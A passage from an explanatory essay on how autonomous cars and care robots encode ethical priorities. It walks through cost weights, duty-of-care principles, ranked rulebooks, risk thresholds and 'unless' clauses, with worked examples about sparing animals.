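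In one of the group's early tests, Gerdes pointed a car at a simulated road crew, according to Autoblog's *Stanford professor examines ethics of autonomous driving* (2015). The car had to either hit the cones or break the law by crossing a double yellow line. Stanford later released a video of a similar test, which Tech Briefs' *Researchers Teach Human Ethics to Autonomous Cars* transcribes. The video shows three responses to an obstacle in the lane.

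When the researchers made the line a strict constraint, the car stopped. When they let the car cross the line, but as little as possible, it passed so close to the obstacle that its passengers would have been very uncomfortable. With a third setting, it moved well into the oncoming lane and left plenty of room.

A small calculation shows how changing one weight can produce all three. Suppose that stopping costs 20 because of the delay. A close pass crosses the line by half a metre and costs 6 in discomfort, while a wide pass crosses it by a metre and a half and costs only 1. To keep the sums short, the car pays once for the furthest point it reaches over the line. These are the total costs at three prices, all of them invented:

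| Price per metre over the line | Stop | Close pass | Wide pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 4 | Wide pass |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 16 | Close pass |
| 40 | 20 | 26 | 61 | Stop |

The car passes with a wide gap when the penalty is below 5, passes with a narrow gap when it is between 5 and 28, and stops when it is above 28. A hard constraint has the same effect here as an infinite penalty.

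The close pass may be the worst of the three, though it looks like a sensible compromise. The car breaks the law whether it crosses the double yellow line by half a metre or by one and a half, and the extra metre could matter a great deal if the obstacle is a road worker or an injured animal. A programmer who treats the law as a cost has to ask what the law is for. A double yellow line is meant to prevent head-on crashes, so the cost of crossing it should depend mainly on whether anything could be coming the other way.

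Gerdes and Thornton do something like this in their simulations of a two-lane road with a shoulder. If both edges of the lane are hard constraints, the car gets stuck behind an obstacle, and together they form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. Where overtaking is legal, the programmers can assign a low cost to moving left, and the constraint against collisions still keeps the car from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. Where the car can't see far enough ahead, the cost of moving left should stay high however long the delay, and the car can use the shoulder if that is safe.

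Gerdes and Thornton defend treating traffic law as a cost by pointing to how people drive. Drivers roll through stop signs, go a few miles an hour over the limit and cross double yellow lines to get past double-parked vehicles. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Gerdes and Thornton admit that a robot programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling", but they expect people to be just as annoyed by a law-abiding robot that holds up traffic.

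### Taxis and ambulances

The mathematics doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Thornton's dissertation draws on virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Since a good chauffeur and a good doctor have different virtues, Gerdes and Thornton suggest that a vehicle's weights could depend on its job. A taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, while an ambulance might keep farther from pedestrians and other vehicles, following the medical principle of doing no harm.

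In the example above, suppose crossing the line has a cost of 7 per metre. For an ordinary car, the close pass costs 9.5 and the wide pass 11.5, so the car passes close. If a taxi counts discomfort double, the close pass costs 15.5 and the wide pass 12.5, so the taxi passes wide. Its passengers are more comfortable, but it goes further into the oncoming lane and breaks the traffic law by a wider margin.

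The ambulance is a harder case because it may have a dying patient on board, and ambulances can legally pass red lights to save time. The virtues of a medic could therefore support driving faster as well as keeping a wider distance, and virtue ethics has no rule for trading one for the other.

Private cars raise a different problem, because their owners may expect them to put the people inside first. The Atlantic's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* suggests that a publicly owned vehicle may not have that obligation. Gerdes and Thornton warn that a car that gives heavy weight to its occupants' safety might give little to protecting pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the occupants less than hitting another car. Their collision rules limit this danger by putting pedestrians and cyclists first, though a vehicle's job can still affect its comfort, its margins and how much it hurries.

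People will disagree about the weights even for the same job. Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that moral preferences vary and that ethical principles built directly into a controller may not cope well with conflicts in complex traffic. Gerdes and Thornton hope that writing priorities as costs and constraints will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss them openly, but that depends on companies publishing these costs and constraints. *Ethics2vec* (2025) proposes a way to work backwards from a controller to the values its behaviour reflects, which might help when companies don't publish them.

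### A duty of care to everyone on the road

Gerdes later took a much stricter view of traffic law. With collaborators at Ford, he argued that the law as a whole already determines what a car should do in a conflict (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*). American drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which requires taking reasonable steps not to hurt them. In a 2023 talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes proposed making this duty the main safety goal for automated cars.

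Under the new principles, a car may break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful action would avoid the collision and obeying the rule would do more harm. This resembles the legal defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, a defendant must show that a person faced a real and imminent threat of significant harm, that there was no reasonable alternative to breaking the law, and that breaking it avoided more harm than it caused.

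Saving time no longer justifies crossing a line. If the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it when the way is clear. If the code has no such exception, the car must wait, and the manufacturer should ask the regulator to change the rule. D'Amato and colleagues accept that this will make some journeys slower. But it means new traffic laws directly change how the cars drive, and companies don't quietly choose which laws to follow.

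The other principle is that a car may not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. D'Amato and colleagues put this into the planner by defining zones around the car. The duty-of-care zone marks the smallest acceptable distance to others, which depends on speed, road surface and who they are. A smaller collision zone, at or just beyond the bodywork, marks an imminent crash. When the planner predicts a crash, it first looks for a lawful path that keeps the car's distance from everyone. If there is none, the car may come closer to whatever caused the danger, but to nobody else. Only then may it break a traffic rule, and the plan must end with the car driving legally again or safely stopped. Without that condition, a planner that looks about ten seconds ahead could avoid one crash by choosing a path that leads to another in the eleventh second.

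Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of an automated car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may swerve across the line. Swerving helps most at high speed. At 60 miles an hour, braking at 8 m/s² takes about 45 metres to stop the car, while moving two metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 22. These figures leave out reaction time and the room needed to straighten up. If another car is coming, the automated car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as possible, and it will probably hit the pedestrian.

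The earlier collision rules give the opposite result because they put avoiding pedestrians above avoiding vehicles, so the car would swerve into the oncoming one. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes explained his later view that the car should try to resolve the conflict "with the person who created it". He reasoned that the people in the oncoming car are obeying the law and are not part of the conflict, and that nobody can reliably predict which crash would be worse. Under this approach, people who follow the rules would have nothing to fear from automated cars, and even someone who steps out carelessly could expect the car to do everything else it can to miss them.

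This is persuasive when the alternative is a head-on crash at speed, but much less so when a slight scrape would save a life. D'Amato and colleagues count every collision as harm, however mild, and one version of their requirement forbids bringing other "actors and/or objects" too close. Read literally, it would stop a car from scraping a wall to save a child. Other passages mention only actors, which would allow the scrape and seems clearly better. Some researchers still prefer to compare risks. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), for instance, proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the perspectives of different road users.

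### A dog in the lane

A dog that runs into the road creates a conflict but breaks no duty, because it has none. Its owner may have been careless in letting go of the lead, but the car will hit the dog, not the owner. Gerdes's idea of resolving the conflict with whoever created it therefore doesn't justify hitting the dog. The same is true of a toddler, although the car at least owes the toddler a duty of care.

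The principle about bystanders applies even when nobody is at fault. A cyclist in the next lane has a right not to be hit, whether the car is swerving to miss a reckless driver, a dog or a falling tree. That right depends on the cyclist's own innocence, so it doesn't matter that the dog is innocent too.

However, the principles don't give the car any duty to the dog itself. D'Amato and colleagues list animals with falling objects as "natural hazards", and it is unclear whether a car may cross an empty double yellow line to spare an animal. The principle permits crossing to avoid any imminent collision that would do more harm than breaking the rule, and they count every collision as harm, however minor. But their legal argument relies on necessity, which in Florida requires a threat to a person, so it would cover crossing the line to avoid a cow but not a cat.

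A Texas ruling they cite held that drivers may leave their lane to some degree, if prudent, to avoid an unexpected fallen branch. A car could presumably do the same for a cat, but only because the cat is an obstacle. A kitten small enough to pass between the wheels might not count as one, even though the car could easily kill it.

Hard braking raises the question of whether the driver behind is a bystander. D'Amato and colleagues let the planner assume that other people act reasonably, and a reasonable driver keeps enough distance to stop. On this view, braking hard for a dog does not involve the driver behind, whereas the Bavarian court expected the driver in front to allow for a car that was too close. American law only partly supports the planner's assumption. Florida courts presume that the driver behind is negligent, but an unexpected stop by the car in front can rebut this presumption.

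Programmers could add another slack variable for animals. They could set a higher penalty for hitting an animal than for crossing the boundary of an empty lane, and keep the duty of care to people as a constraint. The car would then swerve to avoid a dog when the road was clear, but stay in its lane when a cyclist was alongside.

Slowing down early would avoid many of these choices. Thornton's dissertation also describes a controller that adjusts the car's speed at pedestrian crossings by estimating how likely a person is to cross. She tested it in real time on a closed course. An engineer could adapt it for a dog on the pavement, although a loose dog is probably harder to predict than a person waiting to cross.

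## Rulebooks, a ranking of rules for self-driving cars

The Stanford car's slack variables only approximate a strict ranking of rules. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, built a system that uses a strict ranking, in which no breach of a lower rule, however large, can outweigh a breach of a higher one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method used in the company's cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook contains a set of rules and specifies which rules outrank which. The planner uses it to compare the possible outcomes of a manoeuvre.

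### How a rulebook compares outcomes

A rule here is a function, called a violation metric, that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse breach. An outcome is a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road.

The method assumes that the car will sometimes have to break a rule, so the metric has to distinguish serious breaches from mild ones. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. A metric that is 0 below the limit and 1 above it treats 46 and 90 the same. They suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit instead, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed. The second metric gives four seconds at 55 a score of 40 and six seconds at 50 a score of 30, so the car would choose the longer but milder breach.

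For harm to people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone at least slows down as much as possible. A heavy car that hits a person at 10 metres per second pushes them to roughly that speed, which takes about 3,500 joules for an adult of 70 kilograms and 750 for a child of 15. A planner that applied this metric literally and had to hit one of them would therefore choose the child. Rule 9 of the German ethics commission forbids choosing by age, but this metric would do it indirectly, because children weigh less. Measuring the speed of the impact instead would avoid the problem.

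To compare two outcomes, x and y, the planner looks at every rule that x breaks more badly than y. Outcome x is at least as good as y if x does better on some higher-ranked rule each time:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If the rules form a single line from most to least important, they rank outcomes lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. The planner compares the outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

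The planner compares each score only with other scores on the same rule, so the metrics don't need a common scale. Goodall's cost formula needs values for a cat's death and a broken arm in the same units, but the builder of a rulebook only has to rank preventing the broken arm above preventing the cat's death.

### A cat and an ant

Suppose a car uses five metrics. H is harm to people, P is harm to pets, L is how far the car crosses a lane line, D is delay, and I is the number of insects hit. The builder ranks them in that order. A cat is sitting in the lane, another car is following closely, and the oncoming lane is empty. The planner has three options, with invented scores:

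| Action | H | P | L | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Braking scores worst on H because the car behind may crash into this one, so braking is ruled out. Continuing and swerving tie on H, and swerving scores better on P, so the car swerves. The scores on L and D don't affect this choice, so the car would swerve even if that took it three metres over the line and delayed it by ten minutes.

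If a cyclist is coming the other way, the H of swerving rises to 900. Continuing then has the lowest H, so the car drives on and hits the cat. It would do the same if there were a hundred cats in the lane and P were 4,000.

If the animal is an ant, continuing scores 0 on everything except I, where it scores 1. When the oncoming lane is empty again, braking still scores worst on H. Continuing and swerving tie on H and P, but continuing scores better on L, so the car runs over the ant. If the builder moves I above L, the car swerves.

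That change has much larger consequences than the builder may have wanted. The car would now cross a line to avoid every ant it detected, and if nobody was behind it, it would wait as long as the ant took to cross. Leaving I at the bottom has almost no effect, because insects then matter only when two options tie exactly on everything else, including delay. A strict ranking cannot give insects a little weight. The builder could come close by rounding delay to whole minutes, so that the car would choose the path with fewer insects whenever that added only a few seconds.

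### Why nothing is forbidden

In the case with the cyclist, hard constraints against hitting people and pets would rule out every option. Censi and colleagues avoid this by not treating any outcome as infeasible. When all the options are terrible, they write, the car must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option", which it does using the same ranking as in ordinary driving.

The drawback is that a rulebook can't completely rule out any outcome. It also doesn't account for how the car got into such a position, for example by driving too fast past a row of parked vans.

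### Leaving some rules unranked

The builder doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and can stop behind it, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer route. The top rule is not to get stuck, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Two rules rank between them, one about keeping clear of obstacles and one about staying in lane, and neither of these outranks the other.

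This rulebook ranks all three ways of passing the obstacle above stopping, and the shorter route over the line above the longer one. It does not rank squeezing past against crossing the line, because one breaks the clearance rule and the other breaks the lane rule. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a regulator can rank the rules that matter to the public and let manufacturers rank the rest.

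The car still has to act, so the developers add rankings until no ambiguity is left. If the law left P and L unranked, one company's cars could cross the line into an empty lane to save a cat while another's ran it over, and both would comply. The duty-of-care principles that Gerdes developed with Ford also leave unclear whether a car should cross the line to save an animal. A rulebook may not settle this either, but anyone who reads its ranking can see whether it does.

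Censi and colleagues also prove that developers can rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule below all the others, all without reversing any existing preference. This lets a company start with an international rulebook and add local rules, such as which side to drive on. But a new rule higher up could reverse preferences the company has already tested. A manufacturer that adds a rule about animals late will therefore be tempted to put it at the bottom, where it affects the car's choices least.

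### Three tests with a research car's planner

Censi and colleagues tested different rulebooks on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe set up for driving on the left. In the first test, they simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 kilometres an hour), and they limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². It needed about 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision.

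When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by the car's speed on impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. With this change, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

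This second result fits Gerdes's view that a car should resolve a conflict with whoever created it. The crash in this test would have been minor, since the car would have slowed to about 4 m/s by the time it hit the vehicle in its own lane. But at higher speed, a car that strictly followed the ranking would accept a much worse crash to stay blameless. The dilemma also depended on the limit on braking. If the car had been allowed to brake hard, at 8 m/s², it could have stopped in less than 6 metres.

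Ranking collisions by fault could work badly for animals. If a dog runs into the road, the collision is usually not the car's fault, so a company that applied this ranking to animals would put avoiding the dog below avoiding any collision that could make the company liable.

In the second test, the car had to get past a stationary vehicle. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, it stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. With the two rules swapped, it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room. The Stanford team got similar paths by changing the penalty for crossing a line. Swapping two rules is easier to explain to a regulator than changing a penalty from 10 to 2, but it is cruder. With lane keeping first, the planner will pass a few centimetres from an injured animal rather than put one wheel over the line, even if the space beyond is empty, unless a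 higher-ranked rule protects the animal.

In the third test, a car had to move into the left lane before turning left at a junction, with a stationary vehicle in the way. One rule penalised changing lanes close to the junction, and another penalised sharp turning. The researchers gave the two rules equal rank and merged them into a weighted sum, and the path changed with the weight on turning. When that weight was zero, only the distance from the junction counted. Rulebooks therefore still use weights, but only between rules that the builder considers equally important.

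### Two hundred rules and the farm animals

In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for self-driving cars in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen ranked groups. Their one example of a rule for a rare case is "do not scare farm animals".

That rule is harder to turn into a metric than a rule against hitting a cow. A car can frighten a horse without touching it, so impact speed and kinetic energy can't measure the harm. A builder might multiply the car's speed by the seconds it spends within 20 metres of the animal, but a horse used to traffic would hardly notice a car that makes another horse bolt. The rule also covers only farm animals, so it leaves out cats, as does the old British list of animals that a driver must stop for.

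### A tiny risk to people against a dead cat

The cat example assumed that braking was dangerous. Suppose instead that the car behind is a long way back, swerving isn't possible, and braking has a one in a million chance of causing an injury with a severity of 1,000. Braking then has an expected H of 0.001, while continuing has an H of 0 but will certainly kill the cat. Almost nobody would continue, but a strict ranking makes the car do so, because continuing has the lower H and the planner never considers P.

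The objection applies to every rule below the top one. Because harm to people outranks delay, a planner that counted every small risk to people would never leave the depot. Goodall found the same problem in Asimov's First Law.

Cars with rulebooks do drive, presumably because their software ignores most small risks before it applies the ranking. The 2019 method compares outcomes, so H is exactly zero whenever the prediction software predicts no collision, however uncertain that prediction is. The prediction software still contains a threshold below which a risk to people doesn't count, but someone reading the rulebook wouldn't find it.

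Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this objection in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. A plan with violation scores of 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next ranks above a plan with scores of 3.006 and 2, although the difference on the top rule is negligible. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, which can measure how badly a path breaks a rule as well as whether it does, and sort the scores into intervals. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 kilometre an hour might fall into the same interval, and exceeding it by 10 into a higher one. Two plans in the same interval tie on that rule, so the next rule decides between them.

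This solves the problem when both plans are imperfect, but it doesn't save the cat, because Halder and colleagues give full compliance its own interval. An H of 0 and an H of 0.001 still count as different. To save the cat, the builder would have to change the metric so that it is zero for very small risks.

### Tolerances for risk

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, does allow a tolerance that starts at zero. Wongpiromsarn was one of the authors of the 2019 paper and published the new method in September 2026. Each rule now has a way of measuring risk and a threshold for acceptable risk. The planner compares only the excess:

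e = max(0, q − γ)

Here q is the risk that a plan will break the rule, γ is the threshold and e is the excess of q over γ. If the threshold for H is 0.01, braking with an H of 0.001 has no excess and ties with continuing. The car then compares the two plans on P and brakes for the cat. When the following car is close and H is 200, the excess is 199.99 and the car still doesn't brake.

The threshold depends on how the builder measures risk. Suppose hard braking injures someone once in a thousand times, with a severity of 2,000. The expected harm is 2. Another measure, conditional value at risk, is the average over only the worst cases, so it gives rare disasters more weight. Over the worst 1 per cent, the average harm is 200. A threshold of 10 would therefore allow the braking if the builder uses expected harm, but forbid it if the builder uses conditional value at risk.

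Wongpiromsarn tested the method in a simulation of a car merging between two others on a motorway. The rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, how hard the car behind had to brake, a three-second gap, and comfort. The other drivers' behaviour varied in 200 ways, and some of them reacted late or not at all. The second rule limited the deceleration of the car behind to 2.75 m/s², averaged over the worst 10 per cent of cases. The initial plan exceeded this limit by 0.28. The algorithm took less than 22 milliseconds, not counting the simulations, to find a plan that satisfied the top three rules and reduced the excess over the comfort limit from 0.6 to 0.4.

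A rule like the one about the driver behind would be useful for animals. The car could brake for a cat as long as the driver behind probably wouldn't have to brake hard. This would set a numerical limit on how much risk a driver may create for other traffic to spare a fox, a question the Bavarian court left open.

A plan can satisfy the collision rule and still include a crash. Wongpiromsarn measured a collision by how far the two vehicles overlapped in the simulation, and allowed an average of 1.5 centimetres over the worst 5 per cent of cases. Out of 200 cases, the worst 5 per cent is ten, so a plan could pass if the vehicles overlapped by 15 centimetres in one case and never touched in the others. A risk of that size may be reasonable, but people should know that the rule allows it.

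Tolerances resolve only part of the original objection, because the ranking is as strict as before above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, an H of 0.009 doesn't count against braking at all, while an H of 0.02 outweighs a hundred cats.

Another problem is that, below the threshold, the car may use up the tolerance to satisfy any lower rule. It would accept an H of 0.009 to save a cat, but also to avoid a second of delay. Small risks add up, too. If every one of 4,000 cars took ten risks a day, each with a one in a million chance of injuring someone, there would be an injury about every 25 days.

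A builder could deal with the second problem by listing harm to people twice. The ranking would be H with a threshold of 0.01, then P, then H again with a threshold of 0.0001, then L and D. The car could then take a risk of 0.001 to save a cat but not to save time. The method seems to allow this, though every extra entry makes the ranking harder for an outsider to follow.

### When weights give the same order

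Engineers often prefer a weighted sum to a ranking because ordinary optimisation software minimises a single number. Whether weights can reproduce a ranking depends on the metrics. If the metrics record only whether the car kept or broke each rule, doubling the weight at each step up the ranking is enough. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, breaking all three lower rules adds up to 7, which is less than the 8 for breaking the top one. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, use such doubled weights to score how badly a car has done. But this method counts a scratch and a fatal crash as the same breach.

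With metrics that measure degrees, the weight w on the higher rule has to satisfy

w × (smallest possible difference on the higher rule) > (largest possible total from all lower rules)

If H can differ by as little as 0.001 and the lower rules can add up to 4,000, w must be more than 4 million. If H can take any value, there is no smallest difference, so no weight is large enough.

Halder and colleagues' intervals solve this problem because they leave only a few possible scores. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid a collision (scored 0 or 1), make progress (0 to 6) and stay in lane (0 to 3). They multiply these scores by 32, 4 and 1 respectively and add the results. The worst possible total for progress and lane keeping is 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so it can never outweigh a collision, which adds 32. A path that passes the vehicle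 and returns to its lane scores 5, one that keeps to the lane and makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48.

Rounding loses information and can reverse the order of two plans. Halder and colleagues measured the loss on a simplified problem with eight conflicting requirements, using 10,000 random cases, and found that it shrank as they increased the total number of intervals from 8 to 160. The problem involved a point moving along a line, so it tests the mathematics more than driving. The researchers also recommend that an operator or an automatic check approve any deliberate breach before the car carries it out, which is close to the German system of technical supervisors.

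### A controller that only leans towards the ranking

Solving a ranking exactly, one rule after another, can take too long for a moving car. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave up the strict order to make the computation faster. Their controller, developed at Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency, with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints, so breaking even the rule against collisions adds a very large penalty but is not ruled out.

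The controller squares each breach before multiplying it by the weight, so small breaches add little penalty. A breach of 0.001 in the safety tier adds a penalty of 100, as much as a breach of 1 in the comfort tier. The controller may therefore bring the car slightly too close to a pedestrian if that avoids a big enough jolt. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that their weights favour the higher tiers but do not guarantee the order. In one way this handles tiny risks better than a threshold does, because the penalty rises smoothly and there is no point below which a risk to a cat is ignored. However, nobody chose how much comfort a small risk to a pedestrian is worth; that follows from the weights and from the units of each rule, which differ even within a tier.

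They tested the controller in simulation on 150 busy traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. It planned a new path ten times a second, and the median calculation took 28 milliseconds. The slowest took 5.74 seconds without a time limit and 104 milliseconds with a limit of 90 milliseconds. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the controller complied 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for a replay of the human driver. It did worse than the replay on some rules, including staying on the drivable surface (by 2.1 percentage points) and keeping to the speed limit (by 2.3).

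When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight of 10,000, the gap between the controller and the human driver on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million widened it to 1.03 points, so the improvement came from the order of the tiers and not from large penalties. Still, the order changed the result by less than one percentage point. Rules probably don't conflict at most moments of a drive, and an average over the whole drive is a poor measure of the few seconds when they do.

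The full evaluation used 25 rules, none of them about animals. The controller had no separate term for 12 of the rules, including stopping at stop signs and giving way at pedestrian crossings. It often complied with these anyway, because the situation rarely came up or because another rule had the same effect. A company could therefore publish a long rulebook while its cars actively followed only about half of it.

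Ten times a second, the controller records how far it relaxed each of its rules. In the 150 scenes, it relaxed the route-following rule about 17 per cent of the time and the collision rule 2.5 per cent of the time. After a collision with a dog, an investigator could use such a record to check whether a rule about dogs had given way. If the controller had no rule about dogs, the record would show nothing unusual.

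### Does the order match what people want?

Chang and colleagues compared a rulebook with human judgements, using an existing set of 92 traffic situations in which people had said which of two paths they preferred. They collected 19 rules from earlier work and sorted them into groups, because 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. Rules that directly affect people's safety came first, followed by rules about keeping to the road, and then several kinds of precaution.

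The rulebook, a single ranking that was not fitted to the data, agreed with people's preferences 80.9 per cent of the time. Models trained on the same kind of judgements scored between 78.4 and 82.3 per cent. The median person agreed with the group only slightly more often than the rulebook did, about 84 per cent of the time.

When the researchers chose the best order separately for each situation, agreement rose from 81 to 86 per cent. Part of the gain is probably luck, because they tuned the orders on the same judgements they used to score them. But some of the changes make sense. In one situation, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the standard rulebook, the car should swerve to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues also give the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress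 may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

These cases are evidence against a single fixed order. But if the order changes with the circumstances, somebody has to write down which circumstances change it, and the ranking acquires exceptions. It then loses some of the brevity that made it more attractive than a long list of "unless" clauses.

Small changes to a metric also affected the results. The original rule about the correct side of the road required the whole car to be on that side. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs of paths, and agreement fell to about 79 per cent.

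The benchmark also includes 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs through 30 variations of each scenario. The programs broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 per cent of runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario. With 19 rules, some about comfort, most runs break at least one, so a tester needs a ranking to count a collision as worse than an uncomfortable turn. Again, none of the rules mentions animals, so the benchmark can't show whether a car would spare one.

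### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues want national or even global regulations, based on an informed public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving that choice to engineers. They would let manufacturers fill in the details. They consider the safety of people the settled top priority and the order of everything else open to discussion.

This division of labour fits existing law quite well. The German rules put human life first but don't rank animals against property, so a regulator could write them as a rulebook with P and property damage unranked. Under the proposal, a manufacturer could then decide whether its cars hit a dog or a parked van. Manufacturers have a reason to spare the van, because its owner will claim for the damage, while a stray dog has no owner to claim. A regulator that wants to protect dogs would therefore have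 to rank P above property damage.

Surveys like the one Chang and colleagues used could help a regulator find an order that most people accept, but they are weaker evidence about what the order should be. The people who judge the paths may care more about the passengers than about whoever is outside, and animals can't take part. A survey would also need questions about animals that include realistic risks to people before a regulator could use it to settle where P belongs.

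Ranking the rules is only part of the decision. A law could require every car to rank pets above lane lines, and a manufacturer could comply by using a metric that counts only animals heavier than 10 kilograms. Its cars would cross the line into an empty lane to avoid a Labrador, but would stay in their lane and hit a cat. To protect cats, the regulator would have to specify which animals count towards P, how to measure harm to them, and how much risk to people the car may ignore when it brakes.

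## Care robots whose rules carry "unless" clauses

Researchers at the University of York put each rule's exceptions in the rule itself, so a reader can tell when it gives way without knowing how a whole rulebook is ranked. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A SLEEC rule states what the robot should do when something happens, and each "unless" clause names a circumstance in which it should do something else.

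The main example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home and monitors their health. It has cameras, voice recognition and a link to a support team. It can operate the lights and curtains, and the user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

### From principle to rule

The process has five stages, all before the robot meets the situation. First, stakeholders choose the principles that matter for the job. These stakeholders can include users, carers, health workers, lawyers, philosophers and the robot's developers. Townsend and colleagues start with W. D. Ross's list of duties, without ranking them, and add principles such as privacy and autonomy from laws, professional codes and cultural or religious texts.

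In the second stage, roboticists explain what the machine can do, since a rule about facial expressions is useless to a robot that can't recognise them. The stakeholders ask how each ability could affect a principle. They also translate abstract principles into things the robot can act on, so for the dressing robot, autonomy becomes following instructions and obtaining consent. This produces a simple preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

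The stakeholders and experts then look for ways the rule could do harm. Opening the curtains, for example, might let people outside see the user. A lawyer might add that a robot that recognises emotions may have to tell the user so. In the fourth stage, the stakeholders decide which principle matters more in this situation and write an "unless" clause to protect it. Finally, they record how the new rule affects each principle and how severe any harm would be, then return to the third stage, because a new clause can cause problems of its own.

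The process builds on Henry Richardson's idea of narrowing a norm step by step. The stakeholders still have to weigh principles, as Richardson's critics expected, but they do it together and write down the result. That result depends on who attends. If a care home sends managers but no residents, the group may put safety above autonomy more often than the residents would. Townsend and colleagues accept that some disagreements will remain, and they present the process as a proof of concept.

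### Opening the curtains

After two rounds, the curtain rule looks roughly like this:

```
WHEN the user tells the robot to open the curtains
THEN open them
UNLESS the user is undressed, IN WHICH CASE keep them closed and explain why
UNLESS the user is highly distressed, IN WHICH CASE open them
```

The first clause limits the user's autonomy to protect their privacy. But a refusal could upset the user badly, so the second clause makes an exception for distress.

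| State of the user | No clauses | First clause only | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed and distressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Open | Refuse and explain | Refuse and explain |
| Undressed and distressed | Open | Refuse and explain | Open |

When the user is both undressed and distressed, the robot opens the curtains. Townsend and colleagues rate the psychological harm of refusing as severe and accept the loss of privacy. This is debatable, because someone in great distress may not judge well whether they want the neighbours to see them undressed. A human carer would probably fetch a dressing gown first. A robot built to dress people could offer one too, but the rule does not include that response.

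The robot also needs exact time limits and a threshold for distress. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) sets these in a version of the rule that a computer can process. The robot has 60 seconds to open the curtains or 30 seconds to refuse, and the second clause applies when the user's distress is above "medium" on a scale. A robot might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. If it mistakes a calm, undressed user for a distressed one, it will open the curtains and expose them.

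### What a second "unless" refers to

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that "unless" settles less than people tend to assume. If Ana is coming to a meeting unless she is in Rome, we know that she will come if she isn't in Rome. We don't know that she will miss it if she is, because she might join remotely. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't specify what the robot should do when the user is undressed, so the rule needs an "in which case" clause.

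Troquard and colleagues translate the curtain rule into logic:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here a means that the user asks, d means that the user is dressed, and h means that the user is highly distressed. The robot's duties are to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to explain why (s). The symbol ¬ means "not".

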